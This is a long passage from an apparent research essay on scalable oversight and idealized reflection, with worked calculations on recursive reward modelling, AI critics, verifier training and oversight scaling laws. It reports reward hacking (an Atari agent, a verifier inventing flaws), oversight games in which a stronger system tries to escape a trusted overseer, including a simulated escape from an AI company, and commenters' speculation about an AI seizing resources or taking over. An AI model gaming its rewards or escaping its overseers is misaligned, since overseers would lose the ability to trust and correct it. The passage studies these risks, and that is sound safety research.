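| 1 | 56.0 | 48.0 | 58.0 | 23.1 |
| 2 | 56.5 | 26.0 | 65.5 | 19.0 |
| 3 | 58.0 | 32.0 | 76.0 | 21.1 |

When GPT-5 handled the top-level question and a smaller model answered the subquestions, extra depth helped a great deal on questions about pairs but very little on questions about single entries. Qwen3-Coder, which makes more programming errors, scored best with one level of calls. Each further level gave it more chances to pass an error on. The tests had only 50 questions about entries and 20 about pairs, so small differences in the table mean little.

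*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated part of this work with two other models and 20 questions per condition. DeepSeek v3.2 alone always found a given phrase in a long text, and took 3.6 seconds. With one level of calls it was right 85% of the time and took 89 seconds, and with two levels it was right 70% of the time and took 345 seconds. On the task of classifying entries, Kimi K2 scored 86.6 alone, 60 with one level and 55 with two. A model that can already handle the whole text may do worse if it splits the text up.

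How a problem is divided matters as much as how many levels of division there are. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% alone, 50.6% when it could divide the work with one level of calls, and 65.6% when it also had hints about how to divide each problem. On the mathematics problems, it solved 26% alone, 5.6% when it divided the work without hints, and 32% with hints.

Every prompt in the million-move puzzle included the full strategy, which made the puzzle easier. Like an open-ended question, it required a long series of small steps, each relying on earlier ones. But the position of 20 disks fits into a short prompt, and voters who are right all give the same move. Christiano and colleagues' example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system has neither advantage. They split the choice into usefulness, cost and risk, and then into dozens of smaller questions,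 but someone still has to decide how much inconvenience a cheaper system is worth. Two careful people can disagree about that without either being mistaken, so a vote measures which view is more common.

Meyerson and colleagues distinguish between carrying out a plan and having the insight to make one, and their main experiment tests only the first. They have also begun to let models propose ways of splitting a problem and vote on the proposals. Early results are promising, but they come from multiplying large numbers, where every question still has one right answer.

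## Count the human hours in recursive reward modelling

In a question tree, people or models have to produce every part of the answer, whereas in recursive reward modelling people only judge finished work, with the help of AI. Whether this saves time depends on how much the AI helpers speed up each judgment and how many helpers the developer has to train first.

### The induction and its assumptions

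Leike and colleagues start with an agent, A₁, whose task is simple enough for people to judge unaided. They train A₁ using a reward model built from people's ratings. A₁ then helps people judge the next agent, A₂, which helps them judge A₃, and so on.

The argument for trusting the last agent is an induction, like a proof about all the natural numbers. People can align A₁ because they can judge its work. If one agent is aligned, people can use its help to judge and align the next. Every agent in the chain is therefore aligned, provided that four things hold at each level:

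- Judging the work is easier than doing it. Leike and colleagues concede that this can fail for a bare yes-or-no answer, but expect it to hold again if the agent also has to explain the answer.
- Each helper's task is simpler than the task it helps people judge, and the helpers together cover everything that matters. If nobody evaluates a novel's plot, the next agent may take the plot in any direction.
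- Mistakes don't grow as they pass from one level to the next.
- People can supply enough ratings. They can't collect them all in advance, because an agent may learn to exploit a reward model that no longer changes. In one Atari experiment, an agent's predicted score kept rising while its real score collapsed.

### Ten thousand hours for an agent that writes novels

Suppose a developer needs 10,000 ratings to train an agent that writes novels, and reading and rating one novel takes 12 hours. Without help, the ratings take 120,000 hours, or 60 years of full-time work. The developer could instead train three levels of helpers and then the novel-writing agent, with 10,000 ratings at each of the four levels. If every rating takes 15 minutes, the total is 10,000 hours.

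When every level has the same number of ratings, the method saves time only if help cuts the time per rating by a factor greater than the number of levels. Here it breaks even at three hours per rating.

Errors need a separate calculation. Assume that people give a wrong rating 2% of the time even with a perfect helper, and that each agent makes mistakes as often as its raters did. If each percentage point of helper error adds *g* points of error at the next level, the error at level *k* is

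e_k = 2% + g · e_(k−1)

A judge who catches half of the helper's mistakes has a *g* of 0.5. But *g* can exceed 1 if each rating relies on several of the helper's answers, or if the agent in training learns to produce work that the helper misjudges. The table starts from *g* = 1, where each level adds a fixed two points. It then changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row.

| Change | Human hours | Error after the last level |
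|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 8% |
| Twice as many ratings per level | 20,000 | 8% |
| Twice as long per rating | 20,000 | 8% |
| Eight levels instead of four | 20,000 | 16% |
| *g* = 0.5 | 10,000 | 4% |
| *g* = 2 | 10,000 | 30% |
| *g* = 2 and eight levels | 20,000 | No useful limit |

The hours grow only in proportion to each assumed value, while the error is most sensitive to *g*. As the chain gets longer, the error levels off if *g* is below 1 and grows exponentially if *g* is above 1.

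Extra ratings can compensate if people make their mistakes independently. Three raters per item would reduce the 2% error rate to about 0.1%, and the final error at *g* = 2 from 30% to 1.8%. That would take 30,000 hours, still a quarter of the unaided total.

### Summarizing books without reading them

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) measured times close to those in this example when they trained GPT-3 to summarize novels (*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*). GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, so a program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarized the passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. People wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts at every level.

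A person took over 12 hours on average to read a whole book and over an hour more to write a summary. A single task in the tree usually took at most 10 to 15 minutes, less than a fiftieth as long. Wu and colleagues estimate that the time they spent on about 100,000 examples and comparisons would have been enough for summaries of at most 2,000 whole books.

Comparing two summaries was also faster than writing one. For a short passage, writing a summary took about six and a half minutes including the reading, while a comparison took under two minutes when people did several at once. Once the model had learned from roughly 10,000 written summaries, an hour of comparisons improved it more than an hour of writing.

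On average, the best model's book summaries were far worse than people's, though readers gave over 5% of the model's summaries six points out of seven, a score some human summaries also received. The model's whole-book summaries scored lower than its work on any of the separate tasks, because they contained the errors from every level below.

The raters could not correct those errors because they compared each summary only with the text directly below it, which at higher levels was the model's own earlier summaries. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The model was given only a short passage and summarized the request as a marriage proposal. A rater one level up could approve a summary that repeated this mistake.

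Raters also agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. This suggests that the rate of new errors may rise at higher levels, though the worked example assumes a constant 2% per level. Training on the whole tree did no better than training on just the opening passages of each book and the first summary that combined them. Wu and colleagues suspect several causes, including poor inputs and too little tuning, so the result doesn't show that ratings at higher levels are useless.

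People also still had to read whole books to judge the summaries. Wu and colleagues had two people read each of 40 new books. At 13 hours for each reading and summary, this evaluation took about 1,000 hours, which the helpers could not replace.

### Critics that find more flaws

Helpers can also point out flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find flaws in summaries, with or without a list of model-written critiques. An earlier version of the experiment varied the number of critiques.

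| Help | Minutes per summary | Flaws found per summary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.27 | 0.74 |
| Four critiques | 5.82 | 1.06 |
| Eight critiques | 6.26 | 1.31 |

People shown eight critiques took no less time, but they found about 77% more flaws. In the main experiment, the increase was about 50%. In the worked example, this kind of help would lower the error rate but not the hours. The task was already short, so there was little time to save.

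When writers deliberately hid a flaw in a summary, people found it 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with critiques. The models could sometimes recognise a poor answer without being able to explain what was wrong with it, and larger models showed no sign of closing this gap on the summaries. A helper can therefore fail to pass on information that would improve a rating.

Two years later, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models to critique code. Human reviewers, with a median of five years' Python experience, took about 50 minutes per critique. At that speed, 10,000 critiques would take more than 8,000 hours. The models caught more bugs than the reviewers, and on naturally occurring errors people preferred the models' critiques 63% of the time. But the models also reported bugs that didn't exist. People who edited a model's critique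 caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer false ones.

The trained critic also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". Mistakes like these are dangerous in recursive reward modelling because the next level starts from ratings that everyone believes are sound.

McAleese and colleagues could tell good critiques from bad ones because they had paid people to insert bugs and describe them. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) has a weaker model criticise a stronger one, and keeps a critique only if it is relevant and the stronger model then reaches the correct answer. Both methods depend on known answers, but recursive reward modelling is meant for work where nobody has them.

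Sharing a helper can also make raters less independent. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small study in which four people rated a paper using the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The closer agreement may come from the shared critique, and one reviewer who consulted the manuscript warned that the critique could be biased. Three raters who share a helper may therefore remove far fewer errors than the number calculated for independent raters.

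A developer could try to improve the raters. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests selecting and training them carefully and requiring agents to point out their important decisions, but predicts that these measures won't be enough for the hardest tasks.

### Whether criticising a critique is easier

If people can't judge a piece of work even with a critique, a second critic could check the first. Saunders and colleagues left critics of critics to future work, but noted that in theory each extra level would let people supervise harder problems, as an extra round does in debate.

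*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether each level of critique is easier to judge than the one before. The researchers recruited 32 graduates to answer multiple-choice questions. A critic saw two people's answers and reasoning, then chose an answer. A second-level critic also saw two critiques. Because a second-level critique requires five pieces of work in total, the researchers compared it with majority votes that took the same effort. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 64 questions per task.

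| Task | One answer | Vote among answers | Vote among critiques | Critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 55.8 | 60.8 | 60.9 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 81.8 | 86.6 | 90.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 79.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0 | 78.1 | 77.1 | 79.7 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 83.6 | 84.9 | 85.9 |

Most of the second level's large gain over a single answer comes from pooling several people's work. Compared with a vote among critiques, the second level adds between zero and four points, on a test where each question is worth 1.6 points. A third level beat the best vote of equal effort by about four points in English and three in mathematics.

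People then judged the work of AI models that were better at the task than they were. The models wrote all the lower levels, so each person only had to do the last one.

| Test and model | Person alone | Sees two AI answers | Also sees AI critiques | Also sees critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
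| English, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, Qwen2.5-72B | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

Seeing the AI's answers helped most, partly because those answers were already better than the person's own. Adding critiques helped in three of the four settings. Adding critiques of critiques lowered accuracy in three of the four, though by only one to three questions, which could be chance. Wen and colleagues conclude that the difficulty keeps falling as depth increases, but this experiment supports that claim only up to the second level.

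The people also saved little time. They spent 15 to 25 minutes per question at every level and saved at most about 31% compared with answering alone. The four-level example needs a saving of more than 75% to break even. These questions were short, however, and longer work offers more time to save.

When models did all the judging, extra levels of critique mostly did not improve on the first answers. Wen and colleagues found that, on questions the models often got wrong, Qwen2.5-14B was right only 52–56% of the time when given one right and one wrong answer, at every level of critique. When both answers were wrong, it recovered the right one less than 2% of the time, so extra levels corrected almost none of the errors that the first answers shared.

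### A checker for the checker

Training a model specifically to check critiques has worked better. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to find problems in mathematical proofs and to score each proof 0, 0.5 or 1. At first they rewarded it only for matching experts' scores, so it could earn full reward on a bad proof by scoring it correctly and making up the problems. They then trained a meta-verifier to check whether the reported problems were real and justified the score.

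With the meta-verifier's rating included in the reward, the average quality rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the verifier's scores for proofs were no more accurate than before. The meta-verifier also supplied the quality ratings, so some of the gain may come from the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly, rather than better ones.

Shao and colleagues found that checking a reported problem was easier than finding one, and used this to replace human labels:

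1. The verifier analyses each new proof several times.
2. Several meta-verification runs vote on whether each reported problem is real.
3. If enough of the analyses that give the lowest score are confirmed, the proof gets that score. If no problem is confirmed, it counts as correct. Unclear cases go to experts or are discarded.

In the last two rounds of training, this process needed no human labels, and spot checks showed good agreement with experts. Expert graders gave the resulting model 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition.

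The second checker can only examine problems that the verifier reports. If each analysis has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, 64 analyses will all miss it about 0.1% of the time. If the chance is 1%, they will all miss it 53% of the time, and the proof will enter the training data as correct. More computation helps the verifier find flaws that are hard to detect, but it doesn't help with flaws the verifier can't detect at all.

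Mathematics also suits this method because experts can usually agree whether a step is valid. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that open-ended work by agents often lacks labels for which steps are valid, and says it is too early to rank debate, recursive reward modelling and step-by-step checking for agents in real use.

### How long the chain should be

A longer chain makes each step smaller but adds more chances to fail. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) calculate the best length using Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player rated 400 points above its opponent has ten-to-one odds of winning. At each step, a trusted overseer plays against a stronger system that tries to escape oversight. If the overseer wins, that system becomes the trusted overseer for the next step. The chain succeeds only if the overseer wins at every step, so its chance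 of success is the product of the chances of winning each game.

The table applies their formula to a total gap of 800 points in general ability, assuming that ability helps both sides equally. In one column, the game favours the overseer by 400 points when both players are equally able.

| Steps | Game favours the overseer | Game favours neither side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
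| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |

Splitting the gap into steps helps only if the overseer starts with an advantage, and even then four steps work better than eight. If neither side starts with an advantage, a single step works best, but it still almost always fails.

Engels and colleagues estimated the overseer's advantage from four games between language models. For a gap of 400 points and the best number of steps, the chance of success was 9.4% in a simulated escape from an AI company, 10.0% for finding hidden backdoors in code, 13.5% in the party game Mafia and 51.7% in debate. The debate figure is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random. The chances generally fell for larger gaps.

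The models played only single steps, and Engels and colleagues calculated the results for whole chains. They point out that real steps may depend on each other, which could make errors grow or shrink. The calculation also treats a system that loses one game as fully trustworthy in the next, so it does not measure how a helper's undetected mistakes affect later ratings.

A developer could measure *g* directly by planting known mistakes in a helper's work and counting how many extra wrong ratings they cause. Rating 500 altered items and 500 unaltered ones at 15 minutes each would take 250 hours, a fortieth of the total in the worked example. The developer would need to repeat the test during training, because the next agent may learn to exploit mistakes that the raters used to catch.

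## Find the deliberation time assumed by idealized-reflection schemes

Debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling all need people to do some of the judging, so a developer can count the hours they spend. The deliberation in an idealized-reflection scheme is usually defined but never carried out, so adding a thousand years to it requires no extra work. Most of these schemes don't specify how long it lasts.

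### Who deliberates, and for how long

Coherent extrapolated volition sets no fixed deliberation time. When asked how a system could work out what people would want, Yudkowsky imagined upgrading a person's mind. The person might gain new knowledge, think for a year, or grow up for fifty years, but both durations are only illustrations. He measures an extrapolation by its distance, meaning how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At short distance the person would readily agree, at medium distance they would need a long education first, and at long distance they would find the result incomprehensible.

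The deliberators are all of humanity, modelled together because people influence each other as they grow. An AI system predicts the outcome as well as it can and looks for wishes that people would share. Yudkowsky also considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

*Formalizing value extrapolation* (Christiano, 2012) starts from a mathematical description of one person's brain. It puts this emulated person in an imaginary environment with powerful resources, including a computer with no limits on speed or memory, and adopts whatever values they eventually decide on. Christiano expected the person to begin by making the environment pleasant and creating a community to work with, perhaps from copies of themselves. When they finish, they output a number, which the real AI system tries to maximize.

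In case the person accidentally starts a program that never ends, Christiano suggested a way of running programs that stops any of them after, say, a million years. But he wanted the person to be able to run arbitrarily long computations eventually, which rules out a fixed cap on the whole process.

When HCH is used to define someone's considered judgment, it limits the time each person has, perhaps to a day. It doesn't limit the number of people in the tree, so the total deliberation can be endless.

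In Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), too, a user receives a question as a piece of data and has a fixed interval to answer it. The AI's goal depends on what the user would have answered if the question had been different. Leake and Persson set out the mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*. The user can put notes in an answer and have them passed on as the next question, so a chain of 365 one-day intervals contains a year's work. Longer chains give more chances for something to corrupt the notes. If this happens in one interval out of 10,000, a chain of 365 has a 96% chance of avoiding it, but a thousand-year chain has almost none.

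The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill propose that people actually carry out the deliberation. In the long reflection, humanity first makes itself safe from extinction and then takes the time to work out what kind of future to aim for. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord allows people to act before they finish deliberating, as long as they have enough confidence in the general direction before each step that they could not undo.

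| Scheme | Time | Computer | Deliberators | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Open | Whatever the AI has for its predictions | All of humanity, modelled | A rule that looks for agreement |
| Christiano's formalization | Open | Imaginary and unlimited | One emulated person and anyone they create | The emulated person's decision |
| HCH | Fixed per person, open in total | None needed beyond the tree | Copies of one person | A depth limit, if there is one |
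| QACI | Fixed per interval, open in total | Whatever the user has during the interval | The user, with different questions | The clock, then the user's choice to stop the chain |
| Long reflection | Open | Real computers | Humanity | Enough confidence to act |

*The QACI alignment plan table of contents* lists several posts under a heading that describes QACI as an implementation of the long reflection or coherent extrapolated volition. That description makes sense if the user spends the first intervals designing a longer deliberation, because the fixed interval then limits only how the deliberation starts.

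### Acting on a verdict that nobody has computed

A system can aim at the result of an open-ended deliberation without computing it, so such a deliberation can be useful even under a deadline. *Indirect decision theory* defines the value of a possible world as how good one would judge it to be after an idealized process of reflection. The AI should then choose the action with the highest expected value. For this it needs only probabilities for what that judgment would be, which it can have at any time.

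Nobody has calculated the digit of pi that lies 10³⁰ places after the decimal point, but it has a definite value. Suppose an AI can stake one dollar and receive 20 if the digit is 7. With no further information, it should put the chance at 10%, so it should take the bet, which pays two dollars on average. If its goal were defined by the outcome of idealized reflection, the AI would likewise act on an estimate of that outcome, and it could improve the estimate as it learned more without anyone changing the goal.

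Leaving the time open also avoids building in an error. If a developer stops the imagined deliberation after 100 years and the deliberators would have found a serious error in year 101, the AI has to act on the error. Without a cutoff, the AI can take the likely correction into account.

Some verdicts of idealized reflection are easy to guess. Christiano argued that an AI able to follow any reasoning that people can follow would know to avoid torturing anyone, because people already expect that reflection would condemn it. Yudkowsky similarly argued that an approximate model might predict with 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of people would end up agreeing on something, even if it couldn't predict any individual's view. He thought that crude modelling might be enough for what he called emergency first aid.

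A small computing budget need not lead to bad actions if the system can accurately estimate its own uncertainty. Yudkowsky calls the unpredictability of an extrapolation its spread. He wants a young AI to leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down if spread and inner conflict are too great, so a weaker estimator would act less often.

### The estimator needs a guarantee of its own

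Pi is defined exactly, but a system guessing a digit that has not been calculated will be wrong nine times out of ten. A more precise definition would not help, because the system's accuracy depends entirely on what it can work out. The same is true of a system that acts on a prediction of the verdict idealized reflection would reach.

Christiano's definition uses a brain scan to identify the person. One objection in the comments on *formalizing value extrapolation* involves replacing the scan with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint from which nobody can practically recover the original, and adding an instruction to search for the matching scan. An unlimited computer would get the same result from both definitions, but a real AI could learn nothing about the person from the second one unless it could break the hash. Trying every possible one-megabyte scan would take up to 2^8,000,000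 attempts. People could still predict that the person would condemn torture, so it isn't safe to assume that the AI can always reach the conclusions that people can.

Christiano replied that the AI could borrow people's understanding of each other, or ask them. The critic answered that the AI needs a usable model of a person to borrow that understanding, and that to ask about torture it has to connect the word with something in a purely mathematical definition. The critic doubted that an AI would initially have enough computing power to do this, even with the plain scan.

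The comparison with pi also makes estimation look safer than it is. The 10% estimate is sensible, and someone could in principle calculate the digit later. The AI's probability for the verdict of a thousand-year deliberation comes from its own model of people, and nobody can wait to see whether it was right. Developers can check the model on shorter deliberations, but they then have to assume that its accuracy carries over to longer ones.

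The number of decisions and whether they can be reversed also matter. A system that takes thousands of good bets on different digits will almost certainly come out ahead, although it loses most of them. But gains and losses can't average out over a single irreversible decision about everyone's future. If the system estimates a 90% chance that the deliberators would approve, and its estimates are perfectly calibrated, there is still a 10% chance that they would reject what it does.

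The estimator's budget isn't necessarily fixed, because an AI may decide to use more computing power to find out what its goal is. A commenter worried that the AI "might eat the universe" to get it. If further calculation would raise the chance of a correct decision by one percentage point and the whole future is at stake, the AI should be willing to use up to about 1% of all the resources it could ever have. Another commenter called such a system "eventually-Friendly", since it might do great damage before it understood why the damage was bad. Others replied that an AI able to take over the world could probably also work out that it should do so without destroying anything.

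There may also be a limit to how accurately a system can predict individuals. A sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might itself be a person, and Yudkowsky wanted to avoid creating people just to predict them. He accepted this possible limit, but avoiding such simulations could also bias the predictions, which would be worse because the system might then be confident and wrong.

So the estimator is probably reliable for crude verdicts that nearly everyone would predict in advance. When the verdict is less obvious, the guarantee depends on how well calibrated the AI is about deliberations that never happen. Even a perfect estimator would need a specification of which deliberation to predict.

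### More time changes people as well as correcting them

*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the philosophical view behind these schemes, that what a person should value depends on what an idealized version of them would value. The view works best for simple mistakes. For example, a man who loves his puppy would stop caring about its happiness if he learned that it was an unconscious robot. Longer reflection is supposed to do much more, by settling conflicts between a person's values and deciding which to keep.

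One of Carlsmith's examples is a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that she too would become an egoist if she read it. Before reading it, she would call this change brainwashing, though she would call it insight afterwards. If an ideal deliberator has to read everything, that includes this novel.

Correction and drift can therefore look the same from outside. Suppose half of all deliberators start with a mistaken view. Each year of thought corrects a tenth of the remaining mistakes, but 1% of the people drift permanently into values they ought to have rejected. The share with sound views peaks at 77% after about 16 years and falls to 37% after a century. If only 0.1% drift each year, the share peaks at 95% after 38 years. A developer who knew both rates could choose a good stopping point, but estimating them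 requires classifying each change of mind as correction or drift. A scheme that defines the right values as whatever deliberation ends up producing provides no way to do this.

The conditions of a long deliberation could themselves cause drift. A commenter on Christiano's scheme asked whether someone shut in a box for life to answer one moral question might become mentally ill after ten years, or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano answered that a person with an unlimited computer would not have to live like that. However, he thought the person would realise they were in a hypothetical situation, which could change how much they thought hypothetical people mattered. If they decided such people mattered a great deal, they might direct the AI to serve the simulation instead of the outside world.

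Learning also gives people new things to want. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know how a large grid of simulated cells will behave. The hunter-gatherer could not have asked the scientist's question, let alone cared about the answer. After enough time, the gap may be far greater. Carlsmith imagines a descendant of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light that the present Carlsmith can't understand. The descendant insists that choosing a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake, and Carlsmith sees no obvious way to tell whether the descendant is right.

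### Why no length stands out

Carlsmith considers a definition in which ten copies of a person think for a thousand years and take only steps that ten more copies would endorse after a thousand years of their own. He then asks why the definition shouldn't use 100 copies, a billion years, or another layer of checking. He can always describe a process that seems less likely to contain a mistake than the one he has specified.

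The extra checks quickly increase the total thinking time. Ten copies thinking for a thousand years do 10,000 years of thinking in total. If each copy takes one step a year, checking all 10,000 steps requires another 100 million years of thinking, and checking the steps of the checkers requires a trillion. An AI has to predict the result without anyone running the process, and each layer adds more ways for the prediction to be wrong.

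Carlsmith objects that any time limit on reflection is arbitrary, not that it gives people too little time. He grants that a person may reasonably defer to a process that is merely better than their own present judgment. But if the output is supposed to constitute the right values, any cutoff partly determines which values are right. A developer who picks a thousand years rather than two thousand is then making a moral choice without an argument for it.

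Even with unlimited time, different ways of idealizing a person's reflection may lead to different conclusions. David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that one person can't fully appreciate all the lives they might lead. If they live them in sequence, each life affects how they experience the next, so someone who remembers great luxury can't find out how a simple life feels to a person who has known nothing else. They could forget each life before starting another and recover all the memories at the end, but they might not weigh the memories well when they all return at once. Connie Rosati argued in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that taking in so much information would change a person profoundly. The resulting adviser might have no special authority over the person who needed the advice.

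Designers could try to do without the imagined deliberators. *extrapolating values without outsourcing* proposes identifying how human decisions work and then idealizing that procedure "according to its own criteria". This removes the need to choose how many years of deliberation to assume. But people are often unsure how they want to change their minds, and their preferences about this may depend on their mood or recent reading. As Carlsmith points out, a group that disagrees about how to vote can't solve the problem by voting in the best way.

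### Rules for stopping

Christiano lets the deliberators decide when to stop. The designers then don't have to set a time limit, and people who have thought for centuries may know better than the designers when to stop. But they may also put off answering forever. A commenter suggested that someone with unlimited computing power could create attractive company and never get round to the question. The definition would then have no output, and no general method can determine in advance whether a process will ever finish.

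The deliberators' own approval is also weak evidence that they stopped at the right time, because many bad processes would leave their participants satisfied too. Carlsmith notes that someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might well describe the brainwashing as seeing the light.

Yudkowsky would let the length of the extrapolation vary. One rule he would accept extrapolates far enough that people's medium-distance wishes agree with each other and their more distant selves don't object. If that fails, the system may try a second order of steps, and if that fails too, it concludes that humanity does not want anything in the required sense. The rule doesn't require a particular number of years, but a search over settings can find agreement by chance. If each setting has a 5% chance of showing false agreement, trying two independent settings gives about a 10% chance of at least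 one false agreement, and trying 50 gives a 92% chance. Yudkowsky wanted the search to be small for this sort of reason, and he wanted the Last Judge to look at the result.

Another option is to act only where many idealizations agree. Carlsmith expects some agreement even if the details differ, since few of his possible selves would want to fill the universe with helium. A person might reasonably trust any of these selves more than their own unreflective judgment. However, this rule would block some good actions. If each of 20 idealizations independently has a 95% chance of approving a good action, all 20 will approve it only 36% of the time. Allowing up to two to object raises this to 92%. Someone still has to choose the 20, and a bad choice could exclude the ones that would have noticed a problem.

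Yudkowsky sets a lower bar for preventing things than for doing them. He imagines an 80% chance that people's distant selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand. That would be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecake, but it would not justify making people fill their lives with it. He later worried that such rules might make the system too hard to improve, and no longer regarded them as a necessary part of the starting design.

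### A forest, a dam and three answers

Suppose an AI system must decide whether to build a dam that would supply a million homes and permanently flood an ancient forest. Ana's judgment stands in for everyone's. After a day of thought, she would say yes. After a year, much of it spent in the forest, she would say no. After a thousand years, with a greatly enlarged mind, she would say yes again, for reasons she could not follow today.

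| Scheme | Which answer counts | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition, with the lower bar for objections | The year's no outweighs an incomprehensible yes | Leaves the forest alone |
| Christiano's formalization | Whichever answer Ana would stop at | Depends on its estimate of when she would stop |
| HCH, one day per person | The answer from a tree of one-day thinkers | Builds, unless the tree can reproduce what the year taught her |
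| QACI, a single one-day interval | The day's yes | Builds |
| QACI, a chain of 365 intervals | Probably the year's no, if notes can carry what she learned | Probably leaves the forest alone |
| Long reflection | None yet | Leaves the forest alone while people go on thinking |
| Agreement among all three Anas | None, because they disagree | Leaves the forest alone |

In Christiano's scheme, suppose the system assigns a 70% probability to Ana continuing to the thousand-year answer and 30% to her stopping after a year. Building gains one unit of value if she would finally approve and loses three if she would not. The expected value is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so the system leaves the forest alone. At 80%, the expected value is +0.2 and it builds, so a ten-point change in the estimate of when she would stop deliberating reverses the decision.

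The result for HCH depends on why Ana changed her mind. People with one day each could divide up a year's reading about rare species, but they probably couldn't divide up four seasons spent in the forest.

Most of the cautious rules protect the forest because the dam can wait. They work less well when waiting also does irreversible harm. Suppose a disease will kill the forest within a month unless the system sprays the trees with a chemical that will permanently poison the river, and the three Anas disagree about this too. The long reflection can't finish in time, and a rule that requires all three to agree before the system acts will let the forest die. Ana would have a month to think, which is longer than the deliberation behind her first answer and much shorter than the deliberation behind her second.

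## Test whether a short deliberation predicts a longer one

Ana's month of thought is useful only if her view at the end of it is a good guide to the view she would hold after a year or a thousand years. A proof that she eventually reaches the right answer would not show this, because it is compatible with her believing anything before a given deadline. If we took a record of her beliefs that ends at the right answer and replaced the first thousand years with nonsense, it would still end at the right answer.

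### A reasoner that is right in the end

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) proved this about their own method, which gives probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted and revises them every day. Each probability acts as the price of a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true. A method is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits at its prices while risking a limited amount.

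Many good properties follow from this condition. For example, every probability settles on a limit. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 50 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limits are also logically consistent.

But Garrabrant and colleagues also show that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if all its probabilities on day 23 are set to zero. The same theorem covers making this change on every one of the first billion days, so the definition doesn't guarantee that a probability read off on day one billion is sensible.

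Some of the theorems describe patterns that a logical inductor learns "in a timely manner", but they don't set a deadline for learning them. Suppose a program can efficiently list true statements, one for each day, that each take far longer than a day to prove. The probability that the inductor gives to statement *n* on day *n* approaches 100% as *n* grows. The inductor doesn't have to wait for the proofs, which is impressive, but it could still be wrong about the first trillion statements.

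A better design can't fully solve this problem, because no computable rate can cover every statement. Suppose a program could compute, for any provable statement and any level of accuracy, a day after which the statement's probability stays that close to 100%. A computer could then run two searches side by side, one for a proof of the statement and one for a day on which its probability is lower than the program allows. If the statement is provable, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its probability has a limit below 100%, so the second search succeeds. The computer could therefore decide whether any statement is provable, which is known to be impossible. Computable rates may still exist for narrower classes of statement.

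The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct only very loosely limits how badly its prices can behave. It lists all the efficient traders and sets prices against a mixture of them, in which trader *k* with a loss limit of *b* dollars has weight 2^(−k−b). The mixture can gain at most about a dollar, and the other traders' weighted losses total at most two dollars, so trader *k* can gain up to about 3 · 2^(k+b) dollars. With a loss limit of one dollar, the thirtieth trader could gain up to about 6.4 billion dollars. If this trader earns ten cents whenever a price swings from 40 to 50 cents, the bound allows about 64 billion swings. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge the "poor convergence bounds" and call the algorithm impractical.

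### What the latest step reveals

Without a theorem that gives a convergence rate, a developer might track how much the answer changes at each step. The table compares four processes whose answers each change by 0.001 at step 1,000 and keep changing in the same direction.

| How the steps shrink | Movement from step 1,000 to step 10,000 | All movement after step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Each is half the one before | 0.001 | 0.001 |
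| Each is 1% smaller than the one before | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| In proportion to 1/*t*² | 0.9 | 1 |
| In proportion to 1/*t* | 2.3 | No limit |

In the first two rows, the steps shrink geometrically. If we know that each step is at most a fixed fraction *r* of the one before, and the latest step was *s*, then the process is at most *s* · *r*/(1 − *r*) from its limit. In the last row, the process moves 2.3 between steps 1,000 and 10,000, and another 2.3 by step 100,000.

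Mathematicians can prove that the steps of some numerical methods shrink geometrically, but nobody has such a proof for a person thinking about ethics. A person may hold one view for months and then come across an argument that reverses it, as Ana did in the forest, so even a long run of tiny steps is weak evidence that further deliberation would change little.

### The work of finding a coherent view

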